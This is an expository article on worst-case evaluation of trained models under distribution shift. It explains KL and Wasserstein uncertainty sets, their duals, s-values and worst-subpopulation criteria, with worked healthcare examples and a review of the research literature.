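# Worst-case evaluation of trained models over interpretable shifts in the input distribution

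## What it means to evaluate a model on its worst distribution

Distributionally robust evaluation tests a machine-learning model after training has finished. An evaluator specifies a set of ways in which the mix of cases in the available data might change, then estimates how badly the model would perform under the worst of them. The mathematics comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Later researchers mostly used the idea to make decisions or to train models. Using it to check a trained model is newer, and *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) noted that accurate estimation of the worst case had received little attention.

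### From a test set to a shifted population

An ordinary evaluation starts with a fixed model f, which turns an input X (such as a patient's age and test results) into a prediction f(X) of a label Y (whether the patient has a disease). A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label, in the simplest case giving 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average loss over the population the data come from, where P is the distribution that describes which cases occur in that population and how often. Nobody can observe P in full, so the evaluator estimates the expected loss by averaging the loss over a test set of examples that were not used in training.

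Suppose the patients fall into two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the data, and the model is wrong on 5% of its members. Group B makes up the other 20%, and the model is wrong on 30% of its members. The average error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

That 10% depends on the mix of patients as much as on the model. In a clinic where half the patients were in group B, the model would be wrong 17.5% of the time, even if its error rate within each group stayed the same. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the distribution of the evaluation data and that of the data a model receives in use.

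Researchers usually sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives medical examples. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital applies a model trained on younger patients to older ones. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs, as when two hospitals have different rates of a disease with the same symptoms. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, for instance because a revised treatment protocol changes the outcome for the same kind of patient. In a fourth, less familiar type, the disease is as common as before but new imaging equipment changes how it appears in the data.

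Real shifts rarely fall into one type. Butler and colleagues hold that mixtures are more common in healthcare, and they describe a fictional sepsis-prediction model that fails at a second hospital. Engineers there first correct for the different mix of patients, which barely helps, because the hospital's monitors give different readings from the first hospital's for the same patient. They needed to recalibrate the measurements. The 17.5% figure above could be wrong for a similar reason, because it assumes that only the shares of the two groups change and that their error rates stay at 5% and 30%.

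Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, trained two standard classifiers on 2015 data to predict which people use healthcare services. The two had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data from the same year, but their performance diverged sharply in the following years. An analyst could not have used the 2015 average to choose between them.

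Language models show a similar sensitivity. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided a million real user queries by date, type of user and location. They fine-tuned small language models on prompts from one portion and tested them on another, where a stronger model judged their responses against those of models fine-tuned on that second portion. Across 192 settings, the models fine-tuned on the first portion lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between types of user. A model can lose many comparisons narrowly, so these figures are better evidence that prompts shift in ways that matter than of how far quality falls.

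### The worst case and its inverse

An evaluator who does not know which shift is coming can replace the single distribution P with a set U of candidates, the uncertainty set. The worst-case risk is the highest expected loss of the fixed model over that set:

worst-case risk = sup { E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] : Q ∈ U }

The symbol sup stands for supremum, the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds, and for most purposes it can be read as a maximum. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) also want a description of the distribution that produces the maximum. A low worst-case risk increases confidence in the model before deployment, and if the risk is high, the description helps identify the model's weakness.

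In the two-group example, let U contain every population in which group B's share is between 20% and 40% and the error rates within the groups do not change. Error rises with B's share, so the worst population in U has B at 40%, and the worst-case risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. The 40% limit is the budget, the number that controls how far the distribution may move. Raising the limit to 60% raises the worst-case risk to 20%, and removing it raises the risk to 30%, the error rate in group B alone. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the set is stated. If the population in use lies inside the set, the expected loss will not exceed the figure, apart from estimation error.

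A clinic that can tolerate 15% error can also reverse the calculation and ask how far the population would have to shift before the model became unacceptable. The answer is a group B share of 40%. Namkoong and colleagues call the smallest such shift the stability of a system. They argue that analysts can choose a tolerable loss from past data and knowledge of their field, whereas a plausible size of shift is much harder to state. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, had earlier asked how small a shift would reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, look for the smallest fraction of the data at which even the worst subpopulation of that size still has acceptable loss. As Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, this approach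 swaps the objective and constraint of worst-case evaluation. The clinic no longer has to choose a size of shift in advance, but it must still decide whether a 40% share is likely.

### Three neighbouring tasks

Most of the literature on worst-case distributions concerns training. Distributionally robust optimization is the search for the model whose worst case is least bad, written as the minimum over f of the supremum over Q. Evaluation computes only the supremum, for one given f. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) state both problems for language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, and the formulas differ only in the minimum over f.

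Evaluating a model on its worst distribution can take far less computation than training against it. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier method for training against worst-case subpopulations had to solve an optimization problem with n² variables at every step, where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, that is 100 million variables. Evaluation avoids this problem and applies to any model, however it was trained. The method of Thams and colleagues needs only a record of the model's loss on each example, so an outside reviewer could use it without access to the model. If the set of shifts is too wide, training produces an overcautious model, while evaluation leaves the model unchanged but gives too pessimistic a result, which can still keep a good model out of use.

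Evaluating a model on its worst distribution also differs from testing it on single altered inputs. An adversarial example is an existing data point that someone has perturbed to mislead the model. If adding one year to a patient's age flips a diagnosis, the evaluator has found a weak spot but doesn't know how many patients are near it. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) instead shift the whole population and examine how the model's overall output changes when, for example, everyone is older.

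Sometimes the evaluator has data from the target distribution but no labels. Yu and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system developed with patient data from Beijing and Shanghai, and a hospital in Guangzhou that has images of its own patients but no diagnoses. Researchers try to predict performance there from the model's confidence on the new images, from the discrepancy between the old and new data, or from how often separately trained models agree. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem for models already in use, where labels arrive late or never. Its method reproduces the observed shift on older labeled data and measures the loss there. All of these methods need a sample from the new setting. Worst-case evaluation uses only the original data, so it can be done before any shift occurs.

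### Reweighting examples and moving them

An evaluator who has only the original data can simulate a different population in two ways. One is reweighting, which keeps every example but changes how much it counts. Each example's weight is its density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. To raise group B from 20% to 40%, each example from B receives the weight 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and each example from A receives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Without data from any new patients, this gives a weighted average loss of 0.8 × 0.75 × 5% + 0.2 × 2 × 30% = 15%, the same figure as before.

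Reweighting works only where the old and new populations overlap, because it cannot add cases that are missing from the data. In Lin and colleagues' work on language models, this means that any text that can appear in the new setting must have had some chance of appearing in the old one. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a medical example: records from an emergency department cannot be used to estimate how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

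The alternative is to move the examples, such as by adding five years to every patient's age or brightening every image. This can produce cases missing from the data, but the original labels may no longer be correct. Nobody knows whether a healthy 50-year-old patient would still be healthy if they were 55. Without true labels, Monteiro and Loubes cannot compute the model's error, so they track how its predictions change.

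Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, use reweighting to represent subpopulation shifts, such as a change in the demographics of a service's users, and moving to represent data corruption, such as street noise in speech recordings. Their measure assigns a penalty to each operation and finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that pushes the loss past a threshold. Making the penalty for one operation infinite leaves a test of the other alone. They combined the two in one measure because earlier studies had found models that withstand subpopulation shifts but fail under corruption.

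Each operation has a natural measure of size. For reweighting it is usually the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the weights. For the move from 20% to 40% this is

0.6 × ln(0.75) + 0.4 × ln(2) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 ≈ 0.105

| Group B's share | Average error | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 40% | 15% | 0.105 |
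| 60% | 20% | 0.382 |
| 100% | 30% | 1.609 |

If the new population contains even a few members of a group C that is missing from the data, the weight requires dividing by zero and the KL divergence is infinite.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. For example, suppose one population has three patients aged 40, 50 and 60, and another has three aged 45, 55 and 65. Moving each patient in the first population up by five years produces the second, with an average move of 5 years. Moving the 40-year-old to 65, the 50-year-old to 55 and the 60-year-old to 45 produces the same ages, but the average move is 15 years. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 5 years. The KL divergence between these two populations is infinite, because no age appears in both.

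Neither number determines a shift by itself. Moving only the 60-year-old, to 75, also gives an average move of 15 / 3 = 5 years, but the resulting population is quite different. (Monteiro and Loubes square the distances, so one long move counts for more than several short ones of the same total length.) To use the Wasserstein distance with several variables, somebody also has to decide how to weigh them against each other, for example how many years of age count as much as one point of blood pressure. The KL divergence doesn't require that decision, but it also doesn't take into account how closely a new case resembles the old ones.

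### What makes a set interpretable

Now suppose that the evaluator uses an unrestricted set, which allows every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.105. The set contains the population with 40% from group B, but that is no longer the worst member. The worst member gives a weight of about 2.6 to every case the model gets wrong and 0.82 to every case it gets right, regardless of group, and the error reaches 26%. The calculation is correct, and a standard reformulation (the dual) makes it easy even for large datasets. But it is hard to see what a hospital manager would do with the result, because the population it describes is simply one with more of the patients the model misdiagnoses, whoever they are. Li and colleagues complain that sets built on distances follow mathematical convenience and are often difficult to interpret.

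An interpretable set contains only changes that a person can name. Thams and colleagues ask that these changes be realistic, simple to specify, and causally meaningful. In practice, this means naming the variables that may change and those that may not, stating the mechanism of the change, and limiting its size in units that people in the field already use. Stress tests in finance similarly estimate the effects of a specified economic shock.

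Laboratory testing is the standard example. A doctor's decision to order a test is itself a sign of disease, so a diagnostic model may come to rely on it and may then fail at a hospital with a different testing policy. The variable is the test order, the mechanism is the probability that doctors order a test for a patient of a given age and condition, and the budget limits how far that probability may change. Everything else, including the patients' ages, stays fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a real diagnostic model. When they let all the patient features shift together, the worst case had a substantially different age distribution. Shifting only the test orders left the ages unchanged, so the result reflected only the change in testing policy.

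However, a shift can be easy to understand and still be implausible. Thams and colleagues find that if the change in testing is not limited, the worst policy in their example is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do.

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree on three points. The first is how large a shift to allow, since a small budget excludes changes that do happen and a large one includes populations that never will. The second is whether a single dataset can support an estimate of the worst case, because it records the loss on each example but not the conditional risk, which is the model's average loss among all cases that share given attributes. The third is whether the chosen set contains the shifts that occur, because an evaluator who allows only changes that someone has thought to name leaves the rest untested.

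## The case for allowing any shift within a distance

An evaluator who lists the possible shifts in advance may leave out the one that happens. In Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, a worst-case evaluation over patient mixes would not have covered the failure that the second hospital's monitors caused. The alternative is to set only a maximum distance from the data and allow every distribution within it, whatever combination of variables changes.

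Distances replaced an older way of representing uncertainty about a distribution. Scarf's newsvendor model allowed every distribution of demand with a given mean and variance, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share both. Such sets always include implausible distributions that a large dataset could rule out. An evaluator who trusts the data more can shrink a set defined by a distance by reducing its radius.

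Kuhn and colleagues also connect the worst-case criterion to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose mix they don't know, even when the second bet may be just as good. This evidence about how people choose doesn't settle whether a hospital should judge a model by its worst case.

The practical argument is that these problems are easy to solve. For both of the usual distances, the search over all possible distributions reduces to a search over one number.

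### The KL worst case

Let w be the weight that a shifted distribution gives each case relative to the data. The shifted loss is E_P[w ℓ] and the KL divergence is E_P[w ln w]. The evaluator wants the weights that make the loss as large as possible, while the average weight stays at 1 and the divergence stays within a budget ρ. The standard method puts a price λ on divergence and maximizes

E_P[w ℓ] − λ (E_P[w ln w] − ρ)

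Adding a little weight to a case raises the first term in proportion to ℓ and the penalty in proportion to λ(ln w + 1). At the maximum these balance for every case, apart from a constant that keeps the average weight at 1. So ln w equals ℓ/λ plus a constant, and the weights grow exponentially with the loss:

w = exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

Putting these weights back into the expression leaves only the price to find:

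worst-case risk = inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ ln E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

This is the dual in Kuhn and colleagues' survey. Computing it requires only the model's loss on each test example. Every positive λ gives an upper bound on the worst case, so missing the best λ can only make the answer too high.

In the running example, the model is wrong on 10% of cases. With a budget of 0.11, the best λ is about 0.85, and exp(1/λ) is about 3.25. The average of the exponentials is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.25 = 1.225, so each case the model gets wrong has a weight of 3.25 / 1.225 ≈ 2.65, and each case it gets right has a weight of 0.82. The worst-case error is therefore about 26.5%. Using λ = 1 instead would give 26.9%.

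In this population, group B's share rises only from 20% to 27%. Most of the increase in overall error comes from higher error rates within the groups, which rise from 5% to about 15% in group A and from 30% to about 58% in group B. A set that changes only the shares cannot contain such a population. This is a fair argument for unrestricted sets, because error rates within groups do change in practice.

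Another unrestricted set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data, however its members are chosen. The worst of these consists of all the cases the model gets wrong, which are 10% of the data, and an equal number it gets right, so its error is 50%. Group B is also 20% of the data, and its error is 30%.

### The Wasserstein worst case

A KL budget, however large, rules out any population that includes cases missing from the data. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) set out to remove this restriction in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, because two models can produce practically the same samples while the divergence between them is infinite. For example, if one hospital records ages in whole years and another records the same patients' ages in months, the second dataset's divergence from the first is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance between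 them is less than a year.

The dual takes a few lines to derive. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving a case from x to x′, and let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on case x, label included. Take any plan that moves each case X to some X′ at an average cost of at most ρ, and any price λ ≥ 0. Then

E[ℓ(X′)] ≤ E[ℓ(X′)] + λ(ρ − E[c(X, X′)])

because the added term cannot be negative. The right-hand side equals λρ + E[ℓ(X′) − λc(X, X′)]. Replacing each case's destination with the worst one available can only raise it further, so the loss under every permitted plan is at most

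λρ + E_P[ sup over x′ of { ℓ(x′) − λ c(X, x′) } ]

Blanchet and Murthy prove that, under mild conditions, the smallest value of this expression over λ equals the worst-case risk. The only distribution in the expression is the original one, from which the evaluator has a sample. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) still describes such dual forms as a main appeal of sets based on moving probability mass.

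In an example with ten patients, the model already gets one wrong. For the other nine, the smallest changes in age that would produce an error are 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 years, with labels held fixed. An average budget of 0.6 years allows six years of movement in total. The worst case uses all six on the patients who are 1, 2 and 3 years away, which raises the error from 10% to 40%. The dual gives the same value at λ = 1/3, with 0.2 from the budget term and 0.2 from the average. Blanchet and Murthy show that, in general, the worst case under right-or-wrong loss is essentially the share of the original population that lies within a distance 1/λ of an error.

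The inner supremum is a search for an adversarial example, with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the evaluator limits how far each example may move, rather than the average movement, the worst-case risk is exactly what a standard adversarial test measures, which is the average over the data of the highest loss within that distance of each example. A limit of 0.6 years per patient would leave the error at 10%, because no other patient could move far enough for the model to get them wrong. Under a limit on average movement, some patients can move further when others stay where they are.

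This freedom depends heavily on the choice of transport cost. If the loss can grow faster than the cost, as squared error does when the cost is ordinary distance, Blanchet and Murthy's result implies that the worst case is infinite for any positive budget. Moving a tiny fraction of cases extremely far uses little of the budget but adds a huge loss. The 2026 paper on path-space risk extends the dual to several costs with separate budgets, so an evaluator could limit shifts in age and blood pressure separately instead of weighing them against each other, though someone would have to choose both budgets.

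For neural networks, the inner search is also hard. Blanchet and colleagues do this search with repeated gradient steps, as in adversarial training. These steps can miss the worst nearby input, which makes the computed worst case too low. An evaluator who wants a guarantee has to show that the inner search came close to the true maximum, which the KL dual doesn't require.

### How far the data are from a different conclusion

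In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler reverse the KL calculation. They take a conclusion that depends on the sign of a number, such as a positive regression slope, and look for the projection, which is the distribution closest to the data among those that make the number zero. The s-value is exp(−KL) for this distribution. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a very small shift could overturn the conclusion.

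When the number is the mean of a variable Z, the projection again has exponential weights, and

s = inf over λ of E_P[exp(λZ)]

The average on the right is the moment-generating function of Z. The evaluator can estimate it by averaging over the sample. Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, provided the function is finite and has a unique minimum.

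Suppose a clinic tolerates 15% error, and let Z be the loss minus 0.15. In the running example Z has mean −0.05, and the model stops being acceptable when that mean reaches zero. The formula gives s = 0.988, so a shift with a divergence of only 0.012 is enough to reach that point. If only the group shares can change, the shift needs a divergence of 0.105, which corresponds to s = exp(−0.105) ≈ 0.90. The variable-specific s-values in the same paper are based on this kind of restriction.

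Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that statisticians use to warn against relying on summary numbers, illustrates the point. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217 in all four, but the reported s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second set follows a curve that rises and then bends down, so putting more weight on its right-hand side flattens the line at a modest divergence of 0.46. In the fourth set, ten of the eleven points have the same x-value and the other lies above them all, so no reweighting can flatten the line.

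The s-value of 0 for the third set is doubtful. In that set, ten points lie almost exactly on a rising line and one sits far above it. Putting nearly all the weight on that outlier and the point just to its right produces a falling line, so some intermediate reweighting must produce a flat one, and the exact s-value must be above 0. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that their method may find only a local optimum for quantities such as slopes, which could explain the zero. The easy search over a single number works for means, including average losses, but not for every quantity a researcher might want to test.

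### Combining the two operations

In Blanchet and colleagues' stability criterion, which combines moving and reweighting, moving an example costs θ₁ times its weight times the squared distance. Changing its weight from 1 to w costs θ₂(w ln w − w + 1), which averages to θ₂ times the KL divergence. Labels may not change. The criterion is the smallest average cost that raises the weighted loss to a threshold r, so a higher value means a more stable model. Its dual is

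stability = sup over h ≥ 0 of { h r − θ₂ ln E_P[exp(ℓ_h / θ₂)] }

where ℓ_h(x) is the largest value of h ℓ(x′) − θ₁ d(x, x′) over all x′, and d is the squared distance. The inner part is the penalized search from the Wasserstein dual, and the outer part is the exponential average from the KL dual. If θ₁ is infinite, nothing can move, and the result is −θ₂ times the logarithm of the s-value for the same threshold.

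In a toy example, Blanchet and colleagues drew 100 points from each of two overlapping clouds and asked what it would take to raise a logistic regression's average loss from 0.1 to 0.5. When they only reweighted points, nearly all the added weight went to a few near the decision boundary. When they only moved points, many had to move far. When they allowed both and penalized them equally, the points moved moderately and no small group dominated. They consider this last distribution the most reasonable, but they judged it by how the plot looks and had no observed shift to compare it with.

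They then applied the criterion to three prediction tasks: whether Californians earn more than $50,000, whether low-income Californians have public health insurance, and whether Brazilian COVID-19 patients die. On each task they compared a small neural network trained in the ordinary way with one trained on adversarially moved inputs and one trained with tilted loss, which puts exponentially more emphasis on high-loss examples. On the income task, adversarial and tilted training both gave markedly more stable models than ordinary training. Adversarial training did best when the criterion put a small penalty on moving inputs, and tilted training did best when the penalty on reweighting them was small. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

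This test is weaker than it looks because each method did best on the measure closest to its own training objective. Tilted training minimizes λ ln E[exp(ℓ/λ)], the KL dual without its budget term, and adversarial training minimizes the inner part of the Wasserstein dual. The experiment confirms that the criterion can distinguish the two kinds of robustness. But the evaluation data came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score predicts good performance in a new state or year.

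A second set of experiments allowed only one feature to shift at a time and ranked the features by how small a shift was needed to reach 40% error. In the income task, both the neural network and a logistic regression were notably sensitive to the indicator for American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training on that one indicator raised the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features. Sensitivity to the indicator was also notable in the insurance task, and adversarial training on it alone again helped most.

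For COVID-19 deaths, the sensitive feature was age. The logistic regression was highly accurate for patients under 40 and for those 70 or over, but it did much worse in these groups on macro F1, a score that counts deaths and survivals equally. It seems to have predicted survival for the young and death for the old, largely regardless of their symptoms. Training separate models for different age groups substantially improved macro F1 in both groups.

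Practitioners can use these findings, which came from the version of the test in which only one named feature could shift. Reweighting was still unrestricted, but limiting the shift to one feature had already made the set of allowed shifts more interpretable.

### Why the ranking of two models cannot change

Evaluators often want to choose between models, and unrestricted reweighting has a serious defect for that purpose. Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an incorrect one, and model i has average error eᵢ.

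1. The losses are 1 with probability eᵢ and 0 otherwise, so a worst case that depends only on the distribution of losses is some function g(eᵢ).
2. Making more cases wrong cannot lower a worst case, so g never decreases, and e₁ < e₂ implies g(e₁) ≤ g(e₂).

According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), worst cases over KL sets and other divergence-based sets depend only on the distribution of losses. The argument therefore applies to all of these sets and to the worst 20% of cases. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a slightly stronger result for divergences: the two rankings agree strictly until the worst-case error reaches 100%, where models can tie.

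Compare the running example's model with a second one that is wrong on 11% of cases in both groups:

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10% | 11% |
| Worst 20% of all cases | 50% | 55% |
| KL budget of 0.11 | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Group B's share up to 40% | 15% | 11% |

The first model does better in the first three rows, and changing the budget could not reverse that ranking. The second does better in the last row and becomes the better choice when group B's share exceeds 24%. Namkoong and colleagues' two healthcare classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on 2015 data, so the KL worst cases of their error rates would have been nearly identical too.

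Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting each case's weight vary independently of the others. They propose sorting the cases into categories and letting only the categories' shares change. For small shifts measured by a divergence based on squared differences, the worst-case risk is then the average error plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error across categories. In the running example, that standard deviation is 10 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

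They showed this effect in training by fitting linear classifiers on eight datasets to minimize the average loss, the worst-case loss over unrestricted shifts within a KL distance, or the worst-case loss over class shares. Compared with ordinary training, unrestricted robust training raised the average error on all eight datasets and reduced the worst-case error over class shares on only two. On the Adult income dataset, ordinary and unrestricted robust training had average errors of 15.3% and 15.4%, and both reached 30.4% under the worst class shares. The structured method, which trained against shifts in class shares, had an average error of 18.7% and a worst case of 19.1%. It was bound to do well on the worst case over class shares because it optimized for that. But unrestricted training did worse than ordinary training even on the unrestricted worst-case error it was meant to reduce,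 because a higher average error implies a higher unrestricted worst-case error.

The argument fails when losses are graded. A model that assigns probabilities can be slightly or badly wrong, and two models with the same average loss can have very different tails. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the loss is a linear function of normally distributed inputs, the KL worst case is the average loss plus √(2ρ) standard deviations. With a budget ρ of 0.11, a model with an average loss of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.30 has a worst case of 0.39. A model with a higher average of 0.30 but a standard deviation of 0.10 has a worst case of 0.35, so the ranking reverses.

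It also stops working when inputs can move, because the worst case then depends on how far the correctly classified inputs are from an error. In the ten-patient example, an average budget of 0.6 years raised the error from 10% to 40%. Suppose another model gets two patients wrong, but the nearest of the other eight is ten years from an error. The same budget can move only 60% of one patient's probability mass that far, so the error rises from 20% to 26%. An evaluator who wants an unrestricted set to help choose between classifiers should therefore use graded losses or allow inputs to move.

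### Excessive caution and what a bound is worth

The usual complaint about unrestricted sets is that they are too cautious. Gupta and Rothenhäusler concede that the general s-value may be "very conservative", since in practice nobody expects every aspect of a distribution to change. In the running example, the clinic that tolerates 15% error can approve the model only for divergences up to 0.012, which is about as far as raising group B's share from 20% to 26%. If that were the actual shift, the error would be 11.5%. Wrong labels make the evaluation even more cautious, because a correct prediction with a wrong label counts as an error and receives the same extra weight as a real error.

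Defenders can reply that the bound is valid even though it is cautious. The KL set with a budget of 0.11 contains the population with 40% from group B, on which the model's error is 15%. It also contains populations of the same divergence in which doctors, equipment and patients have all changed in ways nobody described. The error is at most 26.5% in all of these populations, so a clinic that could tolerate 27% would not need to settle which variables might shift. The bound is much less useful when the model fails the test, because the evaluator cannot tell whether a realistic shift would cause that much error or only an artificial population weighted towards the model's mistakes. The unrestricted test is therefore a reasonable first check for a model with plenty of margin, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a model.

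The reply also assumes that the future population lies inside the set. A KL set drawn around the sample itself fails this condition for continuous measurements such as blood pressure, because almost no future reading will exactly match one in the test data. The 2015 paper on the Wasserstein metric notes that such a set contains the true distribution with probability zero. The evaluator therefore has to treat the computed figure as an estimate, with its own error, of the worst case around the underlying population.

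The radius that guarantees a Wasserstein set contains the true distribution depends on properties of that distribution, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper compares Wasserstein sets with conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past errors to set a threshold that a new error should rarely exceed. Conformal prediction needs weaker assumptions, but its threshold can be much too high when there are few large past errors to rank. A well-chosen Wasserstein radius may avoid this excess caution.

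## The case for subpopulations defined by chosen attributes

Hu and colleagues wanted to sort cases into categories and let only the categories' shares change. The evaluator then has to choose the categories, and it can be hard to guess which group a model performs badly on. Li and colleagues found that one classifier of satellite images performed about equally well across regions and across years, but very unevenly across combinations of the two, so checking regions and years separately would have missed the problem.

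Li and colleagues have the evaluator choose a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and income, instead of choosing groups. The evaluator also sets a minimum size alpha, then takes the worst case over every subpopulation that can be described with Z and makes up at least a fraction alpha of the data. Z can include continuous measurements or even a text description of the input, so there may be infinitely many of these subpopulations. Li and colleagues compare the criterion to John Rawls's difference principle, under which a society is judged by how its worst-off group fares.

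### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Let P be the distribution of Z in the data. A distribution Q is a subpopulation of size at least α if P is a mixture of Q and some remainder Q′:

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α

The remainder cannot contain a negative number of patients, so Q can make any value of Z at most 1/α times as common as it is in the data. With α = 0.2, for example, 70-year-olds could become up to five times as common. Among patients with the same Z, nothing changes, so the conditional risk μ(Z) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | Z] stays the same. The worst-case risk is

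W(α) = sup { E_Q[μ(Z)] : Q is a subpopulation of size at least α }

To find it, the evaluator ranks the cases by conditional risk and takes them from the top until they make up a fraction α of the data. A short argument shows that no other subpopulation can do worse. For any number η, μ(Z) is at most η + (μ(Z) − η)₊, where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. Averaging over Q, and using the fact that Q multiplies no share by more than 1/α, gives

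E_Q[μ(Z)] ≤ η + E_Q[(μ(Z) − η)₊] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊]

Now let η be the level that the conditional risk exceeds in a fraction α of the data, and let Q consist of exactly those cases. Both inequalities become equalities, so the bound is reached:

W(α) = inf over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊] }

If several cases tie at the cutoff, Q includes only part of them. Investors call this quantity conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst α share of outcomes.

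In the running example, let Z be the patient's group. With α = 0.2 the worst subpopulation is group B, and the error is 30%. With α = 0.4 it is group B plus an equal number of patients from group A, and the error is 17.5%. For any α of at least 0.2, the formula gives W(α) = 5% + 5%/α.

If Z contains the whole input and the label, the conditional risk is the loss on each case, and the result for α = 0.2 is 50%, the same as for the earlier unrestricted set. The choice of Z therefore determines how close the set is to an unrestricted one.

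Adding attributes can never lower the worst-case error, because every subpopulation the shorter list can describe is still available. Suppose group A's older members, who make up 10% of all patients, have an error of 19%, and the rest of the group has an error of 3%. The group's average is still 5%. With α = 0.3, the worst-case error is 21.7% if Z includes only group membership and 26.3% if it also includes age.

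When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, this criterion can reverse the ranking of two classifiers by average error, but the worst case over an unrestricted KL set cannot. In the earlier comparison of two models, the one with the lower average error has the higher worst-case error for any α below 0.83.

Li and colleagues also average the worst-case risk over several subpopulation sizes. For example, giving equal weight to α = 1 and α = 0.2 produces (10% + 30%) / 2 = 20%. They prove that, under a mild condition, taking the largest of a suitable collection of such averages can reproduce any coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the conditional risk. (A coherent measure satisfies four standard axioms of risk aversion.) The KL worst case is one of these measures, so an evaluator could limit changes in Z with a KL budget instead of a minimum subpopulation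 size. Whichever budget is used, the shifts are interpretable because only the chosen attributes can shift.

### The smallest subpopulation with acceptable performance

An evaluator who finds it easier to name a tolerable loss than a size can calculate alpha-star, the smallest size at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable:

α* = inf { α : W(α) ≤ tolerable loss }

W(α) can only fall as α grows, so a bisection search finds the threshold, alpha-star. If alpha-star is small, the model performs acceptably even on small subpopulations, but if it is large, the model may fail on a subpopulation containing most of the data.

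For the clinic that tolerates 15% error, solving 5% + 5%/α = 15% gives α* = 0.5. The worst half of the patients includes everyone in group B, who make up 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of that half. The clinic found the same share when it asked how far the mix of patients could shift.

When no minimum subpopulation size is obvious, Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the size of a known group. For the warfarin data, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they set α = 5%. The guarantee then also covers every other subpopulation that Z can describe and that makes up at least 5% of the data, including ones nobody thought to list.

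Alpha-star covers groups that differ in a characteristic outside Z only if Z describes them too. It also relies on the conditional risk staying the same in the new setting, so even a very small alpha-star would not have revealed the monitor problem in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example.

### Fixing some variables and shifting others

Choosing Z limits which variables the evaluator can select on, but it doesn't stop other variables from changing along with them. If sicker patients are tested more often, selecting patients by whether they had a test also changes how sick the selected group is. Subbaswamy and colleagues wanted to study a change in doctors' testing policy while keeping the patient population the same.

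They divide the variables into three sets. Call them K for the variables kept fixed, M for those that may change, and V for the rest. The joint distribution is then a product of three parts:

P(K, M, V) = P(K) × P(M | K) × P(V | K, M)

Only the middle part, P(M | K), changes. In the testing example, K contains the patient's demographics and disease status, M indicates whether a doctor ordered the test, and P(M | K) is the testing policy.

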